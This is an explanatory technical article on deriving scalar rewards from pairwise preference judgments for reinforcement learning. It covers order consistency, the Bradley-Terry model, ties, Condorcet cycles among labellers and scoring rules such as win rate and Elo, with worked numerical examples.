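# Deriving scalar rewards from pairwise preferences for reinforcement learning

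## What does it mean for a reward to agree with a set of preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes actions with high rewards more likely. The system chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, which gives every available action a probability in each situation. Since a policy may choose different actions in the same situation, the usual aim is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average reward weighted by those probabilities. Much of the field assumes that this aim can cover any task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes the standard wording of that assumption, the "reward hypothesis", which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal.

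For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. Suppose a model answers a prompt with response A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards for these responses are 2, 1 and 0. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.3, and training should move probability towards A. In practice, the objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage of training. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the penalty makes it harder for the policy to exploit flaws in the reward and preserves some variety in the responses.

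### Why judges compare and algorithms count

Some tasks come with a reward, such as whether a program passes its tests. But no test can settle which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better (an example from Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*). For such tasks, developers ask a human or machine judge to pick the better of two responses. Lambert's reason is that judging is far easier than writing, and people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write it themselves. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, add that comparisons are cheap and scalable, and can reward subtle improvements in quality.

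According to Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, earlier work avoided asking people for direct scores because scores might be noisy, poorly calibrated (one person's 7 is another person's 5) and mentally taxing to give. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI judges' comparisons tended to be more stable than their absolute scores and closer to human judgement. Scores and comparisons can also conflict. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases where an AI judge gives one response the lower score and then picks it in a direct comparison. The two are therefore not interchangeable, though such a conflict does not show which one was mistaken.

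Most training algorithms need a numerical reward. One common family samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and raises or lowers the probability of each response accordingly. You can't average "A is better than B" with "C is better than D", so developers first have to convert the comparisons into numbers. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the policy on its scores. Raheja and Pochhi survey the exceptions to this approach. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model, although its formula still contains an implicit reward. Nash learning uses no scalar reward and looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy.

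### A preference graph

Take one prompt and four responses, A, B, C and D, and let a judge compare every pair. Four responses make six pairs. Suppose the judge prefers A to each of the others, prefers B to C and C to D, and calls B and D equally good. The preference graph has a point for each response and an arrow from the preferred response to the other:

```
        A
      / | \
     /  |  \
    v   v   v
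    B → C → D
```

The tie between B and D produces no arrow. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same convention in its study of AI judges comparing responses in groups of four. About 92% of those comparisons produced an arrow, so a typical graph had five or six arrows.

A cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to its start. The graph above has no cycles, so it is acyclic. If the judge had preferred D to B, the arrows B → C → D → B would have formed a cycle. A cycle needs at least three responses, as long as each pair has at most one arrow.

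A set of verdicts is complete if the judge has ruled on every pair, counting a tie as a ruling. It is transitive if X ≻ Z whenever X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z. Our example is complete but not transitive, because B ≻ C and C ≻ D but the judge declared a tie between B and D. "Acyclic" and "transitive" are equivalent when the judge compares all pairs and never declares a tie, but with ties, verdicts can be acyclic without being transitive. *TrustJudge* reports that AI judges produce both cycles and contradictory ties, in which x equals y and y equals z but x does not equal z.

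A missing comparison looks the same as a tie in the picture. B and D have no arrow between them because they were judged equally good. If nobody had compared them, there would also be no arrow, but we wouldn't know how they rank.

### Matching the order

If A, B, C and D have the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, every arrow runs from a higher number to a lower one, so the reward is order-consistent. The rewards 100, 2, 1.9 and −50 are also order-consistent. This first level of agreement depends only on the order of the rewards, so any transformation that preserves their order also preserves the agreement. For a finite set of responses, an order-consistent reward exists whenever the graph is acyclic.

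Our reward gives B a 2 and D a 0, although the judge thought them equal. This is unavoidable, since B has to lie above C and C above D. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the definition of agreement. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) starts from complete and transitive preferences and requires one action to have a higher reward than another if and only if the decision maker prefers it. Under this definition, tied items must have equal rewards. Order consistency is weaker because it constrains only strict preferences.

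A learned reward can agree with the recorded preferences or with a true reward that lies behind them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) uses "order consistency" for agreement with the true reward. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, order consistency requires (r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0 for any two distinct items, so the two differences must have the same sign. A reward can match every recorded preference of a careless judge and still fail this test. Researchers can check a learned reward against the record, but they have to infer its agreement with the true reward from assumptions about how judges err.

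### Matching the frequencies

Ask a hundred people to compare A with B and they will rarely all agree. Then there is more to record than an order, namely how often each response wins, and a reward may try to reproduce that as well. The standard way of connecting the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used for ranking competitors in games:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

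The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. It is one half when the difference is 0, about 0.73 when it is 1, about 0.88 when it is 2, and about 0.95 when it is 3. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, so the rewards are unique only after the reward of one reference item is fixed.

The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived by assuming that, on each occasion, a judge perceives the reward of each item plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula. Other error distributions are possible. Sun and colleagues point out that if the difference between the errors is normally distributed, the result is the older Thurstone model. In that model, when two rewards differ by 1 standard deviation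 of the error difference, the judge prefers the item with the higher reward with probability 0.84.

Matching frequencies is harder than matching an order. Turn the formula around, and the reward gap between two items has to equal the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)). Gaps add up. So if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A is two units above C and must beat it 88% of the time. Suppose that A in fact beats C only 73% of the time. The order is in perfect shape, with A above B above C and no cycle anywhere, but no set of Bradley-Terry rewards reproduces these three frequencies. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general condition: exact scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared pairs. In the example they sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. (These loops are not preference cycles. They run through compared pairs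 in either direction, whoever won.)

If judges always prefer A to B, the log-odds are infinite, and no finite difference in reward can match them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) points out that, under Bradley-Terry noise, judges who make mistakes reveal more about the reward than judges who never do. Mistakes become more frequent as two items get closer in value, so the error rate shows how large the gap is, while a flawless judge reveals only which item is higher. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

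In practice, data is limited. Public arenas that rank whole chatbots come close to having enough, such as one cited by Sun and colleagues with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In ordinary reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the data doesn't show how often one response in a pair would be preferred to the other. The reward model has to estimate that frequency by generalising from similar texts, and the estimate is hard to check because there is no observed frequency to compare it with.

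### Matching gambles and whole policies

A policy that answers with A half of the time and with C half of the time is a gamble between A and C. To say whether it beats a policy that always answers with B, one has to weigh the gain from B to A against the loss from B to C. An order does not contain that information. Here are three rewards that agree completely about the order A ≻ B ≻ C:

| Rewards of A, B, C | Bradley-Terry P(A ≻ B) | Bradley-Terry P(B ≻ C) | Average of the A-or-C gamble | Better policy |
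|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 | neither |
| 10, 1, 0 | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 5 | the gamble |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1 | always B |

At the third strength of agreement, the reward must also rank gambles, and therefore policies, as the judge would. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem shows that there is a utility whose expected value ranks all gambles correctly if the judge's preferences over them meet four conditions. The preferences must be complete, transitive, continuous (small changes in the probabilities do not cause abrupt changes in preference) and independent (mixing two gambles with the same third one does not reverse their order). The utility's zero point and unit are arbitrary, but the ratios of differences in utility are not, so the information is cardinal.

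This asks much more of the judge, and Lambert doubts that people meet the requirements. He holds that essentially none of the axioms is satisfied in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be cyclic when the material is complex, and reduce many qualities to one number. We think the worry is fair, though it does not apply equally to all three strengths. Drifting preferences may still yield a usable order within one batch of four responses, but they are much less likely to yield stable ratios between gaps.

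Bradley-Terry derives numerical reward gaps from choice frequencies, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that the sizes of these gaps, and therefore their ratios, don't measure how important the differences are. They compare two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so the frequencies, and hence the Bradley-Terry gaps, are the same. The frequencies measure how obvious a difference is, even when the difference is trivial.

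The same problem arises when comparing whole models across prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model is better by 0.2 on each of two prompts, while another avoids a critical medical error on a third, an advantage worth 100. Counting wins favours the first model by two to one. They prove that no algorithm that receives only rankings can pick the best model for every possible preference and every set of available models. Zhao and colleagues reach a related result and add that the loss can be large even with unlimited, noise-free comparisons.

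Each stronger form of agreement adds conditions to the one before, so a reward that ranks gambles correctly may not match the choice frequencies. For example, a judge who never errs may have fully consistent preferences over gambles, but no finite Bradley-Terry reward will fit that judge's choices.

### One action or many steps

So far, a whole response has counted as a single action with a single reward. This is the usual treatment for language models, even though they produce a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Theorists call this setup, with one action and one reward for each prompt, a contextual bandit. It is simple because the rewards are assigned to whole responses, which are also what the judge compares.

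A robot crossing a room, or a program playing a long game, by contrast, passes through a series of states, takes an action in each, and may receive a reward at every step. The record of one run is called a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with each reward discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards of three successive steps are 1, 0 and 2, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. The value of a policy is its expected return over the trajectories that might result.

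In a stochastic environment, even a deterministic policy can lead to different trajectories, so comparing policies means comparing probability distributions over trajectories. Noiseless comparisons between individual trajectories give only their order, not how much better one is than another. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that such comparisons are not, in general, enough to find the best policy in a stochastic environment.

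The judge usually compares trajectories, while the training algorithm needs a reward for each step. Abel and colleagues say that a reward realises an ordering of trajectories when their returns fall in that order, and an ordering of policies when their expected returns do. The standard theory also requires a Markov reward, which depends on the current step and not on the earlier history, and for some orderings no such reward exists. One of their examples of a task that a trajectory ordering can express is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under twenty. The judge sees the whole trajectory and can count the steps, but a Markov reward cannot depend on that count unless the state includes a clock.

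## When does a reward that respects every preference exist?

For a finite set of responses, an order-consistent reward exists exactly when the preference graph has no cycle. The proof is short, but it must change if ties count as equalities or the set is infinite. A reward that must also match preference frequencies exists only under a much stricter condition.

### The finite case

If the graph contains a cycle, no reward can be order-consistent. For the cycle A → B → C → A, a reward r would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), so r(A) would have to exceed itself. The same argument applies to longer cycles and to cycles of two. A cycle of two can arise when a judge compares A and B in both orders, picks whichever comes first each time, and both verdicts are recorded.

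For the other direction, take an acyclic graph with n responses. It must contain at least one response that no other response beats. To find one, start at any response and, whenever an arrow enters the current response, step back to the response at the arrow's tail. The walk can't revisit a response, since that would close a cycle, so with finitely many responses it must stop, and it can stop only at an unbeaten response. Bossert and Suzumura (2009) prove this step by induction in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*.

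We give the unbeaten response the reward n − 1 and delete it together with its arrows. Deletion can't create a cycle, so the smaller graph also has an unbeaten response, which gets n − 2, and so on down to 0. For any arrow X → Y, Y can't be unbeaten while X remains in the graph, so X is deleted first and gets the higher reward.

In the earlier example (A beats everything, B beats C, C beats D, B and D tie), only one order respects every preference, so the procedure returns rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D. If the judge had also declared a tie between C and D, D could go anywhere below A, and three orders would respect every preference.

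The proof doesn't require every pair to be compared, so the theorem applies widely, but its result is sometimes trivial. If each response appears in only one comparison, the graph is a set of separate arrows and cannot contain a cycle. An order-consistent reward then always exists, but only because the judge had no chance to contradict themselves. No arrow joins responses to different prompts, so each prompt's graph can be checked for cycles separately, and the comparisons don't determine whether a reward of 3 on one prompt is better than a reward of 2 on another.

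### Two readings of a tie

So far we have treated a tie as missing information, which places no constraint on the reward. A tie adds no arrow, so it cannot create a contradiction. A reward that respects every preference therefore exists exactly when the strict preferences are acyclic.

If a tie instead means that two responses must have equal rewards, no reward fits A ≻ B ≻ C with A tied to C, even though the strict preferences contain no cycle. B, C and D in the earlier example form this pattern.

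Suppose we walk through the record, following strict preferences from winner to loser and crossing ties in either direction. A reward that respects the strict preferences and equalises the ties exists exactly when no such walk returns to its start after using at least one strict preference. Bossert and Suzumura call this property consistency. Suzumura showed in 1976 that it is necessary and sufficient for the existence of a complete and transitive ordering that keeps every strict preference and every tie. For finite sets, this follows from the theorem above. Responses connected by chains of ties form one group, and an arrow runs from one group to another whenever a member of the first beats a member of the second. If the condition holds, no response beats another in its own group, and the graph of groups is acyclic. Numbering the groups as before and giving each response its group's number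 then produces the required reward.

How to interpret a tie depends on why the judge declared it. Bossert and Suzumura distinguish indifference from non-comparability, but a judge who may only answer "A", "B" or "tie" cannot show which they mean. Suppose two people rank three responses from best to worst, one as A, B, C and the other as C, A, B, and the panel declares a tie when they disagree. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about how C compares with each, so the panel ties C with both. If these ties mean that information is missing, any reward that puts A above B will do. If they mean equality, C must have the same reward as both A and B while A has a higher reward than B, so no such reward exists.

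Ties can also come from limited perception. Bossert and Suzumura cite Luce's 1956 example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste very small differences in sugar. Neighbouring cups seem equal, but the first and last do not. Such verdicts (A tied with B, B tied with C, but A ≻ C) violate consistency, even though they may come from a sensible reward. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, a judge who notices only gaps above 1.5 will give these verdicts. A threshold cannot explain A ≻ B ≻ C when A is tied with C, because if both smaller gaps are noticeable, the larger gap between A and C is too. A judge who produces this pattern has either made a mistake or used different criteria for different pairs.

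The usual argument for the stronger condition is the money pump. Suppose someone who has B prefers B to C and C to D but is indifferent between B and D. They will swap B for D at no charge, pay a little to exchange D for C, and pay a little more to exchange C for B. They then have B again and less money. Consistency prevents this. But the argument assumes that people accept swaps between equally good things, and a person who declines such swaps can lose money this way only if their strict preferences run in a circle.

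The missing-information reading seems the safer default for judges comparing texts, because wrongly imposing an equality can leave no reward that respects every preference. Ignoring a true equality does leave an arbitrary gap in reward between two equally good responses, so training may favour one of them for no reason.

### Infinite sets

The proof for finite sets starts with a response that no other response beats, but an infinite set may not have one. For example, if a judge always prefers the longer text and length is unlimited, the preferences have no cycles, but every response loses to a longer one. The length of the text is still a reward that respects every preference.

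More generally, an infinite set of items causes no trouble as long as one can list them as first, second, third and so on. In *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean shows this for complete and transitive preferences by going through the list and giving each new item a number in the right place relative to the finitely many items before it. There is always room, because another number lies between any two different numbers. An incomplete record must first be extended to a complete order. If the record is acyclic, adding all the preferences it implies creates no contradiction, and by a 1930 theorem of Szpilrajn the result can then be extended this way. Texts of finite length over a finite vocabulary can be listed, shortest first, so acyclicity remains sufficient for language-model responses.

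The result can fail when the options cannot be put into a list, as is the case with the real numbers. Suppose each option has a safety level a and a speed b, which can be any real numbers. A judge prefers the safer option and uses speed only to break exact ties in safety. This preference is called the lexicographic order, after the way dictionaries order words. It is complete and transitive, yet no real-valued reward represents it.

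Dean's proof starts by supposing that such a reward r exists. For every safety level a, r(a, 2) > r(a, 1), so the two options mark off an interval on the number line. For any higher safety level a′, r(a′, 1) > r(a, 2), so the intervals for different safety levels do not overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each real number a can be matched with a different fraction. Since all the fractions can be listed, all the real numbers could then be listed too. That is impossible, so r cannot exist.

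By Debreu's 1954 theorem, a complete and transitive preference has a real-valued representation exactly when there is a countable set Z of items such that whenever x ≻ y, some item z in Z lies between them (x is at least as good as z, and z is at least as good as y). The lexicographic order fails this condition because only options with safety level a lie between (a, 2) and (a, 1), so Z would need a different item for every real number a.

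Continuity is easier to check, and it is sufficient when options are described by finitely many real numbers. It requires that if two sequences of options converge, and each option in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. The lexicographic order violates this because (a + ε, 1) beats (a, 2) for every amount of extra safety ε > 0, but the limit as ε goes to 0, (a, 1), loses to (a, 2).

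Any real controller stores numbers with finite precision, so technically only the finite case applies. If safety comes in whole-number levels and speed lies between 0 and 1, the reward 2 × safety + speed gives the right order. But if the safety levels are a hundred times finer, the multiplier has to be about a hundred times larger, and if safety can be any real number, no multiplier is large enough.

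### When a panel votes

When several labellers judge every pair, their majority preferences can be inconsistent even if each labeller is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) assumes that each labeller ranks all the responses without ties. It defines a reward r as capturing the majority preferences if r(X) > r(Y) whenever more than half of the labellers prefer X to Y. The paper proves that, if no pair splits the labellers exactly in half, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, a chain of majority preferences that returns to its start.

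The standard example has three equal groups of labellers. The first ranks the responses A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two thirds of the labellers therefore prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

This is the finite theorem applied to a graph with an arrow for each majority. An odd number of labellers rules out ties. The theorem would hold with ties too, since the definition requires nothing of evenly split pairs, but without them it is enough to check for cycles of three. To see why, suppose the shortest cycle has more than three members, and let W, X and Y be consecutive members, so that W beats X and X beats Y. If W beats Y, leaving out X gives a shorter cycle. So Y must beat W, and X → Y → W → X is a cycle of three, which contradicts the assumption that the shortest cycle is longer.

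With ties, the shortcut can miss cycles. Liu and colleagues use a panel of four elsewhere in their proofs that shows this:

| Labeller | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |
| 4 | B, C, D, A |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each by three votes to one. A and C tie at two votes each, as do B and D. The four responses form a cycle, but no three of them do, so a program that checked only triples would wrongly report that a reward exists.

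### How quickly do cycles become likely?

Liu and colleagues begin with the simplest model of a panel, in which each labeller independently picks a ranking and all rankings are equally likely. Social choice theorists call this impartial culture. With three labellers and three responses, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations. The majority preferences form a cycle only when the labellers hold the three different rotations of one ranking. There are two such sets of rotations, and the labellers can hold each set in six ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 1/18.

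If we divide n responses into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the probability that none of them contains a cycle is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as n grows. For any panel of at least three members, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

The table works this out for three labellers. Its last column counts all triples, including overlapping ones, and shows how cautious the guarantee is.

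| Responses | Guaranteed probability of a cycle | Average number of cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6% | 0.2 |
| 8 | 11% | 3.1 |
| 16 | 25% | 31 |
| 100 | 85% | about 9,000 |

For four responses, the true probability of a cycle lies between 11% and 22%, because four responses can contain at most two cyclic triples. The result requires the number of responses to grow, although Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe it as a result about a growing pool of labellers. With three responses, going from three labellers to an unlimited number only raises the probability from 5.6% to about 8.8%.

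Impartial culture treats all responses as equally good, so Liu and colleagues extend their result to the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A labeller picks a favourite, choosing each response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

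Liu and colleagues' proof guarantees that each group of three responses forms a cycle with probability at least (L²/6H²)^m, where L and H are the lower and upper limits on the weights and m is the number of labellers. With five labellers and an upper limit twice the lower, this minimum is about one in eight million, and it would take about 17 million responses for the guaranteed probability of a cycle among them to reach one half. The real probability is far higher, but the theorem doesn't show that cycles are common in a group of four or sixteen.

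Differences in quality between responses also make cycles rarer. With three labellers and three responses weighted 4, 2 and 1, the probability of a cycle is 2.5%, less than half the probability with equal weights. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, it is below one in ten thousand.

### Do real labellers fit the model?

In the Luce model, the probability that a random labeller prefers X to Y is X's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. So a reward exists that fits the whole population of labellers perfectly. The cycles appear because the panel is a small sample of that population. As more responses are added with weights in a fixed range, more of them have nearly equal weights, and a few votes decide which of them the panel prefers. If the weights are fixed and all different, the cycles disappear as the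 panel grows.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively. We think this conclusion is stronger than the model supports. A reward that contradicts a cyclic vote of five people may still describe the population correctly, and the population is what matters for most purposes. The three equal groups in the standard example are a more serious problem, because their preferences form a cycle no matter how many people we ask. Neither of the two probability models includes such a population.

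Real labellers don't always have a consistent ranking of their own, which adds cycles. But they also don't draw their rankings independently, as the uniform model assumes. People who share a language, a set of guidelines and a sense of what makes an answer correct will agree more often than the model implies, and agreement prevents cycles. Disagreement leads to cycles only when labellers differ in several respects at once. If they differ only in how long they like an answer to be, and each prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, majority preferences never form a cycle, as the economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s.

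Several criteria can produce circular preferences, just as several people voting can. Bossert and Suzumura repeat Raiffa's story of a Mr Jones, whose circular preferences over three properties could arise from choosing, in each pair, the one that is better on at least two of cost, space and location. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for this pattern in benchmark results for language models, treating metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, majority voting by at least one set of three metrics ranked some three models in a circle. The search covered every set of three among six metrics and counted a subject if it had even one cycle, so a randomly chosen triple of models may rarely form one. The result isn't direct evidence about people, but it does suggest that a judge who decides by counting criteria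 could produce cycles without being careless.

### Matching the frequencies exactly

An acyclic majority guarantees a reward with the right order. An exact Bradley-Terry fit must also meet the loop condition from the previous section, under which the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. The condition is necessary because each log-odds value has to equal a reward gap, and the gaps around a loop cancel:

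(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The same cancellation happens in loops of any length.

The converse also holds. Give one response the reward 0, and give every other response the sum of the log-odds along any path of comparisons from it to that reference. Two different paths form a loop, so if all loops sum to zero, the paths agree and the reward is well defined. Its gaps then match the log-odds of every compared pair. (If the comparisons fall into unconnected parts, each part needs its own reference.)

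If A is preferred to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.6, and A to C with probability 0.9, the majority preferences are acyclic, and rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C respect all of them. But no Bradley-Terry reward reproduces all three probabilities. Under that model, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. A probability of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.405, so the sum is 0.81, which means A would be preferred to C 69% of the time. A probability of 0.9 would require log-odds of 2.20.

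If judges compare every pair, checking loops of three responses is enough, but many of these loops are independent. Four responses have six log-odds and only three free rewards, which leaves three conditions, while sixteen responses leave 105. Exact agreement would therefore be very unlikely unless the Bradley-Terry model described how the judges choose.

A Condorcet cycle always breaks the loop condition, because all the log-odds around it are positive, so they cannot sum to zero. Dong and colleagues work out the case where each response beats the next with probability 2/3, which gives a sum of 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. The acyclic example has a perfect order, but its sum is 0.81 − 2.20 = −1.39, a failure of comparable size.

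A fitting program will return rewards anyway. With equally many comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 predicts about 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82. This fit keeps the order, but not every fit does. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labellers rank the responses as A, B, C and three rank them as C, A, B. The majorities are acyclic, so a reward that respects them exists, with C first, then A, then B. But A has the best average rank, because nobody puts it last, and the standard Bradley-Terry fit gives rewards of about 1.5 for A, 1.2 for C and 0 for B, placing A above C even though most labellers prefer C.

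A failed loop is evidence against the logistic formula, but preference probabilities may still depend on reward gaps. The older Thurstone model doesn't fit probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 either, but some other error distribution could give a 60% preference at a gap of 1 and a 90% preference at a gap of 2. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would then fit exactly.

With real data, a loop sum will almost never be exactly zero, so we need to check whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. With 100 comparisons per pair, the loop sum of −1.39 has a standard error of about 0.44, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten, the standard error is about 1.4, and we could not distinguish this example from a perfect Bradley-Terry panel.

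All these conditions assume that each response can have its own reward. A reward model computes rewards from features of the text, so two responses with the same features get the same reward. In the same 2/3 example, Dong and colleagues give the three responses the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature gives the first and third responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split where the labellers favour the third by two to one. The same restriction could prevent a model from fitting preferences that contain no cycles.

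## How are the numbers computed when the preferences are consistent?

The existence proof also gives an algorithm, which repeatedly picks a response that no remaining response beats, assigns it the highest unused number, and removes it. In practice, developers more often count wins, use the Elo rating system from chess, or fit a Bradley-Terry model. All three can give the loser of a comparison a higher reward than the winner, even when the preferences contain no cycle.

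For example, a judge compares all ten pairs among five responses, A through E. The judge prefers A to B, prefers B to each of C, D and E, and calls the other six pairs ties.

```
        A
        |
        v
        B
      / | \
     v  v  v
     C  D  E
```

The graph is acyclic, yet the scoring rules disagree about which response is best:

| Rule | A | B | C, D, E | Always order-consistent? |
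|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a topological sort | 4 | 3 | 2, 1, 0 in some order | yes |
| Longest path downwards | 2 | 1 | 0 each | yes |
| Responses beaten directly or through a chain | 4 | 3 | 0 each | yes |
| Win rate | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.375 each | no |
| Net wins | 1 | 2 | −1 each | no |
| Elo (with small steps) | 1,575 | 1,657 | 1,423 each | no |
| Result against the anchor C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 each | no |

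### Rules that always keep the order

The topological sort used in the proof has to take A first and B second, but it can take C, D and E in any order, so it gives different rewards to three responses that the judge called equal. Averaging each response's reward over all six possible orders fixes this, giving C, D and E a reward of 1 each. The averaged rewards are still order-consistent, because the winner of every comparison has the higher reward in every order. But large groups have too many orders to list.

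The longest-path rule gives each response the number of arrows in the longest chain that starts from it. The longest chain from A is A → B → C, so A gets 2. Without cycles, no chain can visit a response twice, so every chain is finite. A preferred response always gets a higher reward. If X beats Y and the longest chain from Y has k arrows, putting X in front makes a chain of k + 1 arrows, so X's reward is at least one higher than Y's. The rule also uses as few different rewards as possible, since the responses along the longest chain all need different ones.

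If a sixth response tied with all the others, this method would oddly give it 0, the same as the worst responses, because no chain starts from it. We can avoid this by subtracting from each response's score the length of the longest chain that ends at it. A then gets 2, B and the sixth response get 0, and the three losers get −2.

The third rule counts the responses that X can reach by following arrows. If X beats Y, X can reach Y and everything Y can reach. Without cycles, Y can't reach itself, so X's count is higher by at least one.

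All these rules treat every recorded preference as binding, so a single judgment can change a response's score a lot. If the judge had called A and B a tie, A's count of beaten responses would have dropped from 4, the highest in the group, to 0, the lowest. Its win rate would have dropped only from 0.625 to 0.5.

### Counting wins

When the judge compares every pair, win rate and net wins are the same rule on different scales. A response with w wins, l losses and t ties in a group of n has w + l + t = n − 1, so its win rate is

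(w + t/2) / (n − 1) = 1/2 + (w − l) / (2(n − 1))

Net wins of 2, 1 and −1 therefore become win rates of 0.75, 0.625 and 0.375. An algorithm that subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so both rules lead to the same training. *Voting with the Graph*, by Liu and colleagues, compares a win-rate baseline with a method that removes arrows to break cycles and then uses net wins. In any group where the method removes nothing, it trains the model just as the baseline does. When comparisons are missing, the two rules can rank responses differently. A response with one win in one comparison has a win rate of 1 and net wins of 1, while a response with nine wins and one loss has a win rate of 0.9 and net wins of 8.

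Without ties or missing comparisons, net wins always agrees with acyclic preferences, because the responses form a single ranking in which the best has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on. With ties, it can fail in groups of four or more. If X beats Y, that comparison puts X two points ahead in net wins. Each other response Z can reduce this lead by at most one point, either by losing to Y and tying with X, or by beating X and tying with Y. To reduce it by two, Z would have to beat X and lose to Y, which would create a cycle. X therefore stays ahead in a group of three, but Y can draw level in a group of four and overtake X in a group of five, as B does in our example.

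Y needs a tie for each point it recovers, so it needs at least two ties to draw level and at least three to overtake. In Liu and colleagues' groups of four, the judges tied only about 8% of pairs, which should make such failures uncommon. When Liu and colleagues told the judge to declare a tie whenever in doubt, cycles appeared in 2.3% of groups, compared with 6.7% under a more decisive prompt, but this also produced more ties, which net wins handles badly.

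Ranking B above A is a mistake if every verdict is binding, but we are not sure it is one otherwise. As the previous section showed, preferring A to B and B to C while tying A with C points to an error or a switch of criteria. If we changed only A ≻ B to a tie, rewards of 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for the rest would explain all ten verdicts of a judge who notices only gaps above 1.5. If we kept A ≻ B, we would have to change at least three verdicts, one each for C, D and E, to make the verdicts consistent. If verdicts are fallible evidence of quality, there is a better case for ranking B first than A.

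Elo has the same tendency. Every response starts at 1,500. For each comparison, Elo calculates an expected score from the gap in ratings, 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), then moves both ratings towards the actual result by 32 points times the difference between the actual and expected scores. Liu and colleagues' version repeats this over all the comparisons up to 100 times, then rescales the ratings to between −1 and 1. If the steps are small, the ratings settle where each response's expected score equals its actual score, counting a tie as half a win. With a multiplier of 32, they keep moving around those values, but B still finishes above A.

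### Comparing everything with one anchor

Comparing every pair among sixteen responses takes 120 calls to a judge. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, describe two methods from earlier work that need fewer comparisons. For n responses, a knockout tournament needs roughly n log n comparisons, and comparing each response with one sampled reference response needs only about n. They note that the performance lost with the second method has not been explicitly quantified.

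The quality of the result depends on the anchor. In our example, with B as the anchor, A gets a reward of 1, B gets 0.5 and the others get 0, which respects all four preferences. With C as the anchor, B ranks above A. A is the worst anchor because B loses to it while C, D and E tie with it, so three of the four preferences are reversed.

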